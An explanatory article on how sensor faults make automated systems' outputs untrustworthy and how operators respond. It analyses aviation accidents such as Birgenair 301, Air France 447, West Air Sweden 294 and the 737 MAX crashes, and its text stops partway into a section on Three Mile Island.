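# Operator procedures for suspect inputs and untrustworthy outputs

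## What are suspect inputs, and how do they make a system's outputs untrustworthy?

An automated system acts on measurements. An autopilot adjusts an aircraft's pitch according to a speed reading, a plant controller opens a valve according to a level gauge, and a clinical model scores a patient from blood pressure and oxygen readings. When one of those measurements is wrong, the system usually keeps running on the wrong value. The operator, the person who supervises or uses the system while it runs (a pilot, control-room worker, clinician or driver), then has to work out what to believe and what to do by hand. The deployer, the organisation that put the system into use and is responsible for it, decides beforehand what instructions and training the operator will have for that situation.

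A suspect input is a measurement or other piece of data that someone has reason to think is missing, frozen, biased, out of range or falsified. An untrustworthy output is a display, alarm, recommendation or control action that may be wrong, either because an input was bad or because the system itself has a fault. Engineers call it a silent failure when the data are wrong and no alarm sounds.

### The ways an input can be bad

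*Modeling, Detection, and Disambiguation of Sensor Faults for Aerospace Applications* (Balaban, Saxena and colleagues) defines a sensor fault as an unexpected deviation in the signal when nothing is wrong with the thing being measured. The causes it lists are mostly ordinary. A thermocouple, a temperature sensor made of two joined metals, reads low when its bond to a hot surface decays, because the junction is then cooler than the surface. A resistance thermometer that spends long periods at high temperature can drift by several degrees a year.

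If x is the true value and y the reading, simple expressions describe most of the common faults:

| Bad input | Reading | What a simple automatic check tends to catch |
|---|---|---|
| Lost | none, or y = 0 | Usually caught, unless zero is a believable value |
| Frozen | y = c, whatever x does | Caught by a range check only if c lies outside the normal range |
| Biased | y = x + b | A sudden step shows up; an offset present from the start may not |
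| Drifting | y = x + b(t), with b growing slowly | Often missed |
| Noisy | y = x + random scatter | Caught by a check on the spread of the readings |
| Falsified | whatever a person chooses | Possibly nothing, if the values stay plausible |

Some of the right-hand column is based on experiment. *Time series Forecasting to detect anomalous behaviours in Multiphase Flow Meters* (2023) describes a test on instruments that measure mixed flows in a pipe. A model forecast each reading, and an alarm tracked the gap between forecast and measurement, with one threshold for the average gap and another for its spread. Complete failure of a simulated sensor exceeded both thresholds. Loss of precision widened the spread but left the average at zero, and a sudden bias shifted the average. Slow drift left the spread unchanged and moved the average so gradually that it could pass for a real change in the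 flow. The faults were synthetic, and the alarm's thresholds came from the first stretch of data, so a sensor already biased at that point would have shown no sudden shift to detect.

*Tureis* (2026), a study of sensors in smart homes, defines a stuck-at fault as a run of readings that stay constant for longer than expected. It notes that the stuck value can lie inside the expected range, in which case a check for impossible values will not find it. A stuck sensor and a healthy one also look the same while the true quantity is steady.

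Falsified data fit none of the sensor-fault equations, because a person chooses the error. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (2026) separates such attacks from its sensor-fault scenarios for roughly this reason. Its "Drift" scenario adds a constant offset, which Balaban and colleagues would call bias. They complained that the field had no agreed names for sensor faults, and it still has none. A specification that requires tolerance of "drift" is therefore too vague to be much use unless it gives the equation and the size of the error.

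When a check flags a reading, the fault may still be in either the sensor or the machine. Jombo, Zhang and Lu (2024), in *Sensor Fault Detection and Diagnosis*, consider telling the two kinds of fault apart the field's most significant challenge. A high temperature reading may mean a bad thermometer or an overheating bearing, and the right responses are nearly opposite.

### From two pressures to a speed

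Airspeed shows how one bad measurement spreads. An aircraft does not measure its speed through the air directly. A pitot tube, a small probe that faces forward, senses total pressure: the pressure of the surrounding air plus the extra pressure due to the aircraft's motion. Ports on the side of the fuselage sense the surrounding (static) pressure alone. An air data computer subtracts one from the other and converts the difference to a speed. In simplified form:

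v = √( 2 (pₜ − pₛ) / ρ₀ )

Here pₜ is total pressure, pₛ is static pressure and ρ₀ is the standard density of air at sea level, 1.225 kg/m³. Because ρ₀ is the same at every height, the result is indicated airspeed. This differs from true speed at altitude, but pilots use it to avoid a stall.

For an aircraft flying at 5,000 feet and 250 knots indicated, or 128.6 metres per second, the formula run backwards gives a pressure difference of about 10,100 pascals. Static pressure at that height in the standard atmosphere is about 84,300 pascals, so total pressure is about 94,400. If ice then seals the probe and its drain hole, it traps that pressure inside. When the aircraft climbs to 10,000 feet, static pressure falls to about 69,700 pascals. The computer subtracts as usual and converts the difference, about 24,700 pascals, to 201 metres per second, or about 390 knots.

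The aircraft's actual speed at 10,000 feet is not part of that calculation, so the display would read 390 knots whether the correct indicated speed was 250 knots or 150. The example assumes a perfect seal, a standard day and incompressible air. The full formula, which allows for compression, gives about 378 knots.

The pressure in the probe was frozen, but the displayed speed rose smoothly, as a correct reading might. *Unreliable Airspeed Indications*, a reference article for pilots, describes the false readings that other blockages produce. If the probe is blocked but its drain hole stays open, the indicated speed in level flight tends to fall towards zero. If the static ports are blocked as well as the probe and drain, the indicated speed stays constant whatever the aircraft does. If only the static port is blocked, the altimeter freezes and the airspeed reads too low in a climb and too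 high in a descent.

### Birgenair 301

On 6 February 1996, a Boeing 757 operated by the Turkish airline Birgenair took off at night from Puerto Plata, in the Dominican Republic, and crashed into the Atlantic about five minutes later, killing all 189 people on board. *Final Aviation Accident Report Birgenair Flight ALW-301*, by the Dominican investigation board (JIAA), traced the false airspeed readings to an obstruction in the captain's pitot tube. The aircraft had been on the ground for 20 days, and the investigators believed that nobody had fitted the probe covers. They thought mud or insect debris had probably blocked the tube, but nobody recovered it to check.

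The fault was easy to see on the runway, where the captain's airspeed indicator was not working. He remarked on it just after the routine call at 80 knots and continued the take-off using the first officer's readings. When static pressure fell as the aircraft climbed, the indicator started giving readings, and the captain said, "It began to operate."

The formula reproduces much of what followed. If the probe was sealed at sea level on a standard day, the trapped pressure is 101,325 pascals, and the false speed depends on altitude alone:

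| Altitude (ft) | Simple formula (kt) | With compressibility (kt) | Speed in JIAA's report (kt) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 576 | 114 | 113 | 121 |
| 4,300 | 302 | 295 | about 300 |
| 5,344 | 334 | 324 | 327 |
| 6,688 | 370 | 357 | 352 |
| 7,040 | 379 | 365 | 349 |

JIAA's narrative labels the first of these speeds groundspeed, but it is probably the false airspeed, because the aircraft had already passed 120 knots on the runway. The calculation fits less well near the top of the climb. It omits the 757 computer's corrections for temperature and angle of attack, and the seal may not have been perfect.

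Because speed varies with the square root of the pressure difference, the false reading rose fastest in the first few hundred feet and almost immediately looked believable. By the same formula, it passed 200 knots near 1,800 feet and 250 knots near 2,900. Somewhere in that part of the climb, the captain's faulty instrument probably showed the same speed as the first officer's correct one, and a crew that compared them at that moment would have seen nothing wrong.

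At about 3,500 feet the captain had the centre autopilot engaged. FAA's *Boeing 757-200*, the US aviation regulator's account of the accident, explains that with engine thrust fixed for the climb, the autopilot controlled speed through pitch, raising the nose to slow down and lowering it to speed up. It took its speed reading from the captain's side, so when that false reading rose above the selected climb speed, the autopilot raised the nose. Normally this would have lowered the reading and ended the correction. But as the aircraft kept climbing, static pressure kept falling and the reading rose again, while the real speed fell. At 5,344 feet the captain's side indicated 327 knots, while the first officer's showed 200 and falling.

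The false airspeed reading also set off an overspeed alarm at 6,688 feet, although groundspeed was only 199 knots and the nose was 15 degrees up. The captain had the alarm's circuit breaker pulled to silence it. Twenty-four seconds after the alarm began, the stick shaker started, a device that vibrates the control column to warn of a stall. This warning was correct because it depended on angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, which was measured independently of the blocked probe. JIAA named the probable cause as the crew's failure to recognise the stall warning and recover, following their confusion over airspeed.

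A flight-control module on the aircraft had already detected the disagreement. According to NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1996), a letter that the US accident investigators sent while the Dominican inquiry was still open, the module compared the two pilots' airspeeds and triggered two low-priority messages, "MACH/SPD TRIM" and "RUDDER RATIO", when they differed by 10 knots for 5 seconds. According to the manual, one message needed no action and the other required pilots to avoid abrupt rudder inputs and observe some landing limits. The manual did not mention that the two together meant an airspeed disagreement. The Fokker 100, by contrast, showed an amber "COMPARE SPEED" caution at the same 10-knot difference.

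The data recorder stored airspeed only from the captain's computer, so the flight record was also affected. Investigators recognised those values as invalid since they did not fit the other data. They knew the first officer's airspeed reading was 200 knots because he had said it aloud near a microphone.

### Redundancy, independence and fallback

Redundancy means having more than one way to obtain the same information. On the 757, the captain's display, the first officer's display and a standby indicator each drew on separate pressure sources, and the standby worked directly from its own probe and port, without a computer. Two other displays showed groundspeed derived from inertial sensors. Nobody used the alternate-source switch on the captain's panel, which would have put the first officer's air data on the captain's display. The NTSB concluded that using the switch would alone have removed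 the false reading and prevented the overspeed warning.

Redundant sources help only to the extent that they are independent, meaning that they do not share the suspect sensor, its power supply or its computer. The captain's display, the autopilot and the overspeed warning all agreed on that flight, but one blocked tube fed all three, so their agreement was no evidence that the airspeed was correct. A useful cross-check compares the suspect value with at least one source that shares none of these components. James Albright, a pilot who has written a detailed retelling of the accident, gives the practical rule that if two of three independent airspeed systems agree, those two are probably right. Engineers call this rule voting when a computer applies it. The rule fails when one event, such as icing, disables most of the systems at once (a common-cause failure).

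A fallback is the simpler way of working that the operator uses while the system is not trusted. When the airspeed reading is suspect, the pilot disconnects the automation and flies without the reading, by setting a pitch attitude and engine thrust known to give a safe speed for that phase of flight.

It is unclear whether the Birgenair crew had a written procedure to fall back on. JIAA cites a section of the airline's operations manual with recommended pitch and throttle settings for flight with an untrustworthy airspeed indicator. NTSB found no procedure in the airline's operating manual like those at American Airlines and Delta, which told pilots to select the alternate source. FAA mentions a paragraph added to the training manual eight months before the accident, but says investigators could not establish whether the crew had been briefed on it. The three accounts may describe different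 documents, and none shows the crew using any such guidance.

Knowing which sources are still good is harder. The engine pressure ratio, a common measure of thrust, may itself be unreliable when pressure probes are blocked, so *Unreliable Airspeed Indications* recommends using engine speed and fuel flow instead. The same article describes a 757 flight out of Accra in 2009 whose commander, like Birgenair's, took off with a failed airspeed indicator. The crew later switched the left-hand air data selector to its alternate source and believed this had isolated the faulty computer from the autopilot, but the flight management computers still took their speed from that computer. High in the climb, the flight management computers detected a false overspeed and commanded the nose up, until the co-pilot pushed the control column forward. The aircraft returned safely.

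Several sensors can also fail in the same way at once. *Automatic drift correction through nonlinear sensing* points out that when exposure to the measured substance causes drift, sensors in that substance are likely to drift at similar rates, so comparing them reveals little. Similarly, icing that affects every pitot probe on an aircraft can make all the airspeed indicators agree on a wrong speed. Agreement with an outside source doesn't settle the matter either, because that source may rely on the same faulty data. Later in 1996, another 757, Aeroperú flight 603, took off with tape over its static ports. Albright recounts that the crew trusted their altimeter because it agreed with the altitude that air traffic control gave them by radio, but the controllers were reading that altitude from the aircraft's own transmissions.

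## At which step do operators go wrong when their data are false?

Birgenair's captain noticed on the runway that his airspeed indicator was not working, but a few minutes later he was relying on it. Human-factors researchers analyse cases like his by dividing the operator's response into steps and looking for the first one that failed, because the remedy depends on which step it was. An operator who never noticed the fault needed a better alarm, while one who noticed it but misread it needed a clearer message or better knowledge of the system. If the operator understood the fault and still did the wrong thing, the procedure or the practice was probably to blame.

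### The step model

The steps derive from the work of Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer who studied how people run complex plants. His "step ladder" lists seven states between the first sign of trouble and the manual response: activation, observation, identification, interpretation, task definition, procedure formulation and execution. In the early 1990s Roth and Mumaw, working for the reactor manufacturer Westinghouse, based a checklist on it for the mental demands that a severe accident places on control-room operators. Boeing later adapted the checklist for the cockpit, with fewer steps:

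| Step | What the crew has to do | A breakdown when the airspeed is false |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Notice that something is abnormal | Flying on with a false reading that looks plausible |
| Understand | Work out that the reading is false and what else depends on it | Leaving the autopilot connected to the bad source |
| Prioritise | Deal with the most urgent problem first | Working through a minor message while the speed decays |
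| Select an action | Choose the right procedure | Opening the checklist for some other fault |
| Execute | Carry the procedure out properly | Setting the right pitch and the wrong thrust |

An analyst finds where a crew went wrong by reading the accident report, judging whether the crew completed each step, and marking the first one they failed. Birgenair's captain completed the first step on the runway. His failure is classed as one of understanding because he later treated the instrument as recovered and engaged an autopilot that depended on it.

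### Thirty-one airspeed failures

Sathya Silva of MIT and Roger Nicholson of Boeing applied the model to 31 accidents and serious incidents in *Categorization of Unreliable Airspeed Events Using Rasmussen's Human Performance Model* (2012). In all seven accidents, the pilots had no visual cues outside because they were in cloud, in poor visibility or over water.

Crews received an alert in 80% of the events, but most of these alerts were indirect. The "MACH/SPD TRIM" message on the Birgenair aircraft, for example, indicated a consequence of the bad airspeed without identifying the airspeed as the problem. Most crews noticed that something was wrong with the airspeed, but eight of them did not understand the problem. Those eight were roughly 30% of the crews that noticed, which implies about 27 cases of detection in all.

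Silva and Nicholson attributed five of the eight cases to gaps in knowledge or training. Three of those crews did not know the autopilot's limitations, and one failed to recognise a stall or recover from it. The fifth, like the crew of Aeroperú 603, relied on altitudes read out by air traffic control. They attributed the other three cases to cognitive tunnelling (attention fixed on one display or explanation) or confirmation bias (favouring evidence that fits existing beliefs). Two of these crews distrusted the correct indicator, and one blamed turbulence.

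In all the fatal accidents, the crew's response broke down while they were detecting or understanding the problem. Breakdowns at later steps were associated with less severe events. Crews who responded properly at every step completed their flights without leaving the normal flight envelope, the range of speeds and attitudes in which the aircraft is meant to fly.

Some crews lost control even though one of their airspeed indicators was correct. The failures were split fairly evenly between those that affected one indicator and those that affected several, and so were the losses of control. In two events every indicator stopped showing any airspeed, and neither crew lost control. Two cases prove little, but a crew cannot conclude from a blank display that the aircraft is flying too fast.

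Contradictory warnings may explain much of the confusion. In nine of the 31 events the overspeed and stall warnings sounded together, and six of those nine flights left the normal flight envelope. A pilot responds to an overspeed by slowing down and to a stall by lowering the nose and regaining speed, so obeying the wrong warning worsens the actual problem. The stall warning was the valid one in five of the nine events and the overspeed warning in two, while the records of the other two were inconclusive.

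Pilots should not always believe the stall warning when airspeed data are suspect, even though it depends on angle of attack, while the overspeed warning usually depends on airspeed. In the accidents, the stall warning was valid every time and the overspeed warning was mostly false, but in the incidents, false stall warnings outnumbered false overspeed warnings. Airspeed can also affect the stall warning, because some aircraft suppress it when the measured airspeed is very low, to prevent nuisance alarms on the ground. A blocked probe can therefore silence a stall warning that should sound in flight.

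### The 99-in-100 target

None of this shows how often crews must respond correctly. Boeing took up that question after Air France 447, an Airbus A330, crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009 and the industry began a wide review of unreliable airspeed. *Unreliable Airspeed* (Fucke, Nicholson and Mumaw, 2012) describes the company's method, the Cockpit-operations Reliability Evaluation Worksheet, or CREW. The analyst calculates how reliable crews need to be, rather than estimating how reliable they are, and then judges whether the cockpit, procedures and training support them well enough to reach that level.

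The calculation is short. Certification guidance allows a catastrophic event at most once in a billion flight hours, a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour. Boeing's search of safety databases put unreliable airspeed in flight at about 10⁻⁷ per hour. If p is the chance that a crew mishandles such an event, and every mishandled event ends in catastrophe, then:

10⁻⁷ × p ≤ 10⁻⁹, so p ≤ 10⁻⁹ / 10⁻⁷ = 10⁻²

At least 99 crews in 100 must respond correctly. This target depends on the event rate, so if airspeed failures were ten times as common, 999 crews in 1,000 would have to succeed. It also relies on a count that excludes unreported events. On the other hand, it assumes that every crew failure is catastrophic, which is a severe assumption, since many crews in Silva and Nicholson's set made mistakes and landed safely.

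A team of safety engineers, human-factors specialists and pilots judges how well crews are supported by answering about 100 yes-or-no questions, each about a factor that helps or hinders them. Detection is harder when an indication looks normal and is wrong only in context, as with the Birgenair airspeed. Choosing an action is harder when no alert points to the checklist, or when the pilot has to watch an instrument for some time before knowing which checklist applies. Execution is harder when the task is physically demanding. CREW also has a step for intentional deviation, in which a crew with a different explanation of the problem knowingly departs from the standard recovery. The team still has to judge whether the factors add up to 99 in 100, but it does so one step at a time and leaves a record that others can check.

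For unreliable airspeed, Fucke and colleagues found that crews responded appropriately during take-off, and they credited the well-trained speed check at 80 knots. Responses in flight "cast doubt" on the expectation that 99 crews in 100 would perform reliably. They gave no observed success rate to compare with that target, so the size of any shortfall is unknown. The difference between take-off and flight is still plausible. During take-off, pilots know when to check and what to compare, and they can still stop, while a crew in the climb has no set time for such a check.

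Later Australian evidence makes the take-off result look too favourable. After an A330 left Brisbane in 2018 with covers on all three pitot probes, the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) reviewed other take-offs with airspeed faults. Its *Alerts and guidance for unreliable airspeed indications on take-off* (2022) concludes that crews were not detecting the problem early enough, or that other factors delayed or prevented a decision to stop. The ATSB blamed a lack of guidance and alerts that were absent or easy to miss, and thought the concern very likely applied to many aircraft types. *Instruction and guidance for unreliable airspeed on take-off*, also from the ATSB, adds that Airbus's A330 guidance on whether to continue or reject a take-off had not mentioned unreliable airspeed. A drilled check seems to help most with detection, but as Birgenair showed, crews can detect the fault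 and still make the wrong decision.

### Do accidents break down at a different step?

The two 2012 papers describe the accidents differently, even though Nicholson worked on both. Silva and Nicholson place the fatal breakdowns at detection and understanding. Fucke and colleagues, citing the same analysis, place most of the problems in accidents at understanding and action selection, and most of the problems in incidents at understanding.

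Part of the difference could come from how failures are counted. A crew that misunderstands the fault will usually choose the wrong action too, so counting every failed step gives more failures at action selection than counting only the first. This does not explain why detection is missing from the second description. Understanding is the only step on which the two descriptions clearly agree.

Later reviews cover more accidents but fewer airspeed faults. Mumaw, in *Analysis of alerting system failures in commercial aviation accidents*, had examined 46 accidents and major incidents by June 2017, covering hazards from low speed to high terrain, and found an alerting failure in 42 of them. Mumaw, Haworth and Feary (2019), in *The Role of Alerting System Failures in Loss of Control Accidents*, looked at 28 events in which pilots lost track of the aircraft's speed, energy or attitude. Both reviews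 scored each hazard separately, so one flight can appear more than once:

| Where the response failed | All hazards, Mumaw | All hazards, Mumaw and colleagues | Unreliable airspeed only, Mumaw and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alert | 17 | 17 | 1 |
| Alert not detected | 11 | 10 | 1 |
| Alert not understood | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Wrong action | 16 | 16 | 2 |
| Wrong priority | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Poor execution | 4 | 5 | 0 |
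| Total | 54 | 52 | 5 |

Most of these hazards did not involve false data, so the finding that detection is the largest problem and understanding one of the smallest does not overturn the 2012 result. In a typical low-speed event, the airspeed indicator was correct and nobody was looking at it, which is a failure of attention. The five airspeed cases are the relevant ones, and they are spread across four rows. The two reviews also draw on overlapping sets of accidents and share an author, who worked on CREW as well, so they are not independent confirmation.

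In practice, misunderstanding a fault is hard to distinguish from choosing the wrong action. Mumaw found two crews who knew they had an airspeed problem but never reached the right checklist, and classified their errors as action selection. Another analyst might classify them as misunderstanding, reasoning that a crew who fully understood the problem would have looked for that checklist.

For Air France 447, the step at which the crew went wrong depends on which hazard is scored. Mumaw and colleagues recorded a wrong action in response to the unreliable airspeed and a lack of understanding in response to the stall warning that followed. Four of their five airspeed failures developed into a stall or near-stall, so a crew that mishandled the false data usually had a second, more urgent problem to diagnose.

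The step at which crews go wrong also depends on the age of the aircraft. According to Mumaw and colleagues, Boeing's jets had no alert for unreliable airspeed until the mid-1990s, when the 767 and 747-400 gained an advisory message on a screen. From 1997 some models added a sound and a light, but the wording still did not make clear that the airspeed was unreliable, and messages about resulting faults could crowd it out. The 787 introduced an explicit "airspeed unreliable" message in 2011. Without an alert, the crew has to detect the fault unaided. An indirect alert helps the crew detect the fault, but they still have to work out the cause, and Silva and Nicholson found that many crews had difficulty doing so. Their 31 events may therefore be a poor guide to how crews would fail with an explicit message.

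### What accident files can reveal about understanding

The 30% figure comes from accident and incident files, which over-represent flights that went badly, so it can't be read as the share of all airspeed failures that crews misunderstand. Suppose that crews handle 99 of every 100 failures well, and that the one mishandled case and two of the well-handled ones become serious incidents. A third of the serious incidents would then involve a mishandled response, even though the crews had met Boeing's target exactly. Mumaw and colleagues acknowledge that there are no public data on how often crews recover from these hazards, and without such data nobody can work out from a share of accidents how often crews fail. The sample is also small. Even if the cases had been drawn at random, eight in 27 would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 16% to 48%.

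Understanding is also the step that investigators can observe least. Baxter (2000), in *State Misinterpretation in Flight Crew Behaviour*, a thesis on crews who misread the state of their aircraft, notes that such misreadings are unobservable and infrequent, which makes data on them hard to gather. Silva and Nicholson inferred understanding from behaviour. They took a crew's attempt to recover by engaging the autopilot as a sign that the crew had not understood the fault. That is reasonable, but a frightened or overloaded pilot might engage the autopilot while knowing that the airspeed was false. The inference also makes one of their results partly circular, because analysts who judge understanding by whether the crew acted well will tend to find that crews who understood the problem had good outcomes.

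Chandra, Sparko and Kendra (2023), in *Flightcrew Response to Aircraft System Failures, Malfunctions, and Systems Not Functioning as Expected*, make a broader objection to models of this type. The models describe one person thinking, although an airliner has a crew of at least two, and they ignore stress and the misleading cues that make a suspect input difficult to handle. Scoring against a "correct" response can also be unfair to the pilots. Roelen and Wever, whose review of 476 accidents Chandra and colleagues summarise, marked a crew wrong for following its airline's manual wherever the manufacturer's manual differed.

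The limited evidence from outside the accident files suggests that operators go wrong at the same middle steps. Chandra and colleagues describe an experiment by Au (2005), who showed 16 Boeing 737 pilots a poster of the flight deck and described the signs of five failures, none of which had its own warning light. The pilots had trouble identifying the cause and choosing the right procedure, even with no danger and no aircraft to fly. None of the five was an airspeed fault, but the task was similar because the pilots had to infer the problem from its effects.

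In another study that Chandra and colleagues review, Burian and Barshi (2003) read 107 voluntary reports of abnormal and emergency events and judged that crews had handled 25 of them well. Pilots coped with the emergencies they had trained for but often felt unprepared for the rest. *Information Management to Mitigate Loss of Control Airline Accidents*, a NASA paper, reports that unreliable airspeed can still confuse even highly skilled and trained pilots, and that they do not always understand what the checklist is meant to help them find out.

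## How have accident investigators explained these failures?

Official investigators have to explain why a trained crew went wrong at a particular step, and their recommendations depend on that explanation. French and Swedish investigators both state that they do not apportion blame, but they still decide which causes to name.

In the Air France, West Air Sweden and Boeing 737 MAX accidents, crews faced conflicting indications and several alarms within seconds. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and on the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, operators noticed no alarm that pointed to the false information and relied on it for hours.

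### Air France 447

On 31 May 2009 an Airbus A330 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris with 228 people on board. At 02:10 UTC the next day, while it was cruising at about 35,000 feet, ice crystals probably blocked its pitot probes. According to the French accident investigation bureau BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), the speed on the left-hand display was wrong for 29 seconds, the standby speed for 54 seconds and the right-hand speed for 61 seconds at most. The aircraft hit the sea four minutes and 23 seconds after the blockage. The original fault had ended long before the impact, and the aircraft had been in a stall for most of the descent.

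The captain was resting and two co-pilots were at the controls. When the measured speeds disagreed, the autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected, and the flight computers changed to a control mode without the usual protection against stalling. The fault display showed these consequences one after another, but no message mentioned the disagreement in airspeed, which several computers had detected. New messages replaced old ones so quickly that reading them took time the pilots needed for flying.

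Both co-pilots noticed and said that they had lost their speed indications, but neither called for Air France's procedure for doubtful airspeed, in which pilots fall back on known pitch and thrust settings. The pilot flying made large inputs to keep the wings level and pulled the nose up sharply. Within about 20 seconds the aircraft was climbing at 6,000 feet per minute. It lost speed and left its flight envelope less than a minute after the autopilot disconnected. A stall warning then sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither pilot mentioned it.

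The design of the stall warning made a late recovery harder. The computers treated angle-of-attack measurements as invalid whenever the measured airspeed fell below 60 knots, which stopped the warning. Deep in the stall, lowering the nose made the measurements valid again and restarted the warning. At least twice the pilot flying responded by raising the nose, which silenced it. The flight director, a pair of green bars that show the pilot which way to steer, also disappeared and reappeared several times. BEA thought the flight director's commands might have contradicted the correct response to a stall, but could not establish whether the pilot was following them.

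BEA first listed the events that caused the accident. After the blocked probes, nearly all of them were things the crew did or failed to do. The crew made unsuitable control inputs, did not connect the loss of speed readings with the procedure, and did not recognise the stall. BEA then explained those failures. Neither co-pilot had trained in manual flying or the doubtful-airspeed procedure at high altitude. Their simulator exercises had presented the fault as a simple disagreement between indicators, without the many messages that accompanied the real fault. They had practised stalls at about 10,000 feet, in sessions where they knew the warning was coming. No cockpit display clearly showed the airspeed disagreement that the computers had detected.

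Part of the explanation predates the flight. Airbus, Air France and the regulators all knew that ice crystals could block these probes, and Air France had begun fitting a newer model, finishing its first aircraft on 30 May, the day before flight 447 departed. The companies and regulators considered the operational risk covered because a procedure existed. But crews in earlier incidents had repeatedly failed to apply that procedure, some because they thought it unnecessary or unsuitable at high altitude. The reporting system did not reveal this, partly because those flights had landed safely and their crews' reports often lacked detail.

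The investigators therefore questioned the assumption behind the procedure as well as its use. Certification had rated a total loss of airspeed information as "major", a grade below "hazardous" and "catastrophic", because pilots were expected to keep control first and then diagnose the fault. On this flight the pilots lost control first, which prevented them from diagnosing the fault. A single event had disabled both safeguards, which BEA called a "common failure mode" of the safety model, by analogy with redundant sensors that fail together.

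It issued 41 recommendations, many of them about search and rescue or flight recorders. On false data, it asked European regulators to study a dedicated warning for such faults, and to review how the flight director reappears and the conditions under which the stall warning works at very low measured speeds. It also called for simulator training to include surprise, and for compulsory human-factors analysis of in-service incidents.

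### West Air Sweden 294

On 8 January 2016, a CRJ200 with two pilots on board was carrying mail from Oslo to Tromsø on a moonless night when one of its displays gave a false reading. *Accident in Oajevágge, Norrbotten County, Sweden on 8 January 2016* (2016), by the Swedish accident investigation authority (SHK), traced the accident to a fault in one of the aircraft's two inertial reference units, which measure its attitude. The faulty unit fed the captain's display, which showed the nose rising steeply while the aircraft flew level. The unit's self-test accepted the values as valid, so the display showed no failure flag.

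| Seconds from the start | Captain's display | First officer's display | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Pitch begins to rise from 1° | Level | The captain is briefing the approach |
| 2 | About 15° nose up, with a flashing caution | Level, with the same caution | The captain exclaims |
| 3 | Pitch still rising | Level | The autopilot disconnects and the elevators move nose down |
| 4–5 | Above 30°; caution gone, red arrows pointing down | Caution still shown | The aircraft begins to descend |
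| 13 | Red arrows pointing down | More than 20° nose down; caution gone, red arrows pointing up | The first officer says "Come up" |
| 17 | – | – | Speed passes the operating limit |
| 80 | – | – | The aircraft hits the ground inverted |

The first officer's column is a reconstruction because the recorder stored attitude only from the faulty unit, much as Birgenair's recorder stored only the captain's airspeed. SHK calculated the aircraft's true motion from other data and considered the match very good for the first 23 seconds. It assumed that the right-hand and standby displays were working.

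A caution for this fault appeared when the two displays differed by more than four degrees, and both pilots had practised the matching procedure in a simulator. But the display also had a "declutter" function, which removed secondary information at extreme attitudes so that pilots could concentrate on recovery. The designers had set it to remove this caution too, so a false reading of 30 degrees triggered the function and hid the warning about the fault. The caution flashed at most four times on the captain's side. No manual mentioned that it would disappear, and it stayed on in the training simulator, so a pilot might reasonably have learned to trust a display without it.

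The captain pushed the nose down, following the arrows on his display. The manoeuvre lifted both men against their belts and set off more alarms, including one for low oil pressure. For the first dozen seconds, the pilots only swore and exclaimed. By the time they tried to work together, the arrows on their two displays pointed in opposite directions. Neither pilot mentioned the standby indicator, which would have shown them which display was right.

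SHK attributed the accident to "insufficient operational prerequisites for the management of a failure in a redundant system" and did not name a pilot as a cause. The contributing factors it listed were the lack of an effective system of communication for abnormal situations, poor guidance from the instruments, and the effect of the first violent manoeuvre on the pilots' ability to think. SHK asked regulators to stop displays from removing relevant cautions. It also asked for standard calls across the industry, so that a pilot who saw the nose rising would say "Nose high" and the other would confirm it or, if unable to, compare the displays.

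The recommendation about displays follows directly from the evidence, while the one about calls is less certain to work. The elevators moved about one second after the captain's first exclamation, so a call and reply could hardly have prevented the initial push, although they might have stopped it within a few seconds. SHK reported no trial in which surprised crews managed such an exchange. It argued that nobody can foresee every instrument fault, so a general habit of speaking up is worth more than a new exercise for this particular fault.

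### The two 737 MAX accidents

Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Ejere on 10 March 2019, killing 157. Both aircraft were nearly new Boeing 737 MAX 8s. In both, the left angle-of-attack sensor read far too high, by about 20 degrees on the Lion Air flight and 59 degrees on the Ethiopian one.

That reading activated the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software Boeing had added to improve the aircraft's handling at high angles of attack. When the flaps were up and the autopilot was off, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the adjustable surface at the tail, to push the nose down for up to about ten seconds. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading was still high, MCAS acted again five seconds after they released the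 switches.

The false measurement also affected other systems. The captain's stick shaker warned of a stall, and separate alerts showed that his airspeed and altitude disagreed with the first officer's. The Lion Air crew asked controllers for their altitude and speed. They countered more than 20 nose-down movements in six minutes, but did not fully counter the last few. The Ethiopian crew discussed the cutout switches, which disconnect the stabiliser's electric motor, and appear from the recorded data to have used them. By then the stabiliser was so far out of position that they had to keep pulling on the control column. About half a minute before impact, electric trim was working again, and MCAS pushed the nose down once more.

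According to NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing had assumed that pilots would readily recognise an uncommanded movement, counter it with the controls, re-trim at once, and follow the memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser. On that basis, it rated an unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", the same rating that certification had given to the loss of airspeed readings that occurred on Air France 447. The assumptions were consistent with FAA guidance, and Boeing used them on all its models.

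When Boeing tested pilots in a simulator, engineers made the stabiliser move as MCAS would have moved it, but did not simulate the sensor fault behind the movement. The test pilots saw the trim wheel turn and felt the forces on the column, but had no stick shaker and no disagreement in speed or altitude readings. The accident crews had all of these together. The NTSB concluded that Boeing's assumptions had not adequately accounted for how several alerts affect a pilot's choice of procedure. Tests of how operators handle false data should therefore introduce the fault at the sensor, so that all its effects appear.

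The seven recommendations to the FAA covered more than the 737 MAX. Under them, the agency would make manufacturers of all US-certified transport aircraft consider every alert that could accompany a failure. It would also develop validated methods for checking assumptions about pilots and require systems that show crews which action to take first.

This review of US certification was based on preliminary accident reports. It was intended partly to focus on the manufacturer's assumptions, not to identify every cause. Responsibility for the Ethiopian accident remained in dispute after Ethiopia published its final report in December 2022. That report emphasised MCAS, and both the American and French investigators publicly objected that it contained too little about the crew's performance.

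### Three Mile Island and the Royal Majesty

At Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, a control-room light led operators to think that an open relief valve was closed. On 28 March 1979, a loss of feedwater raised the pressure in the reactor's cooling system, and the valve opened to release it. The valve should have closed again within seconds, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for two hours and 22 minutes. The light showed only whether the valve was receiving electric power to open, so it went off when that power did, even though the valve was still open.

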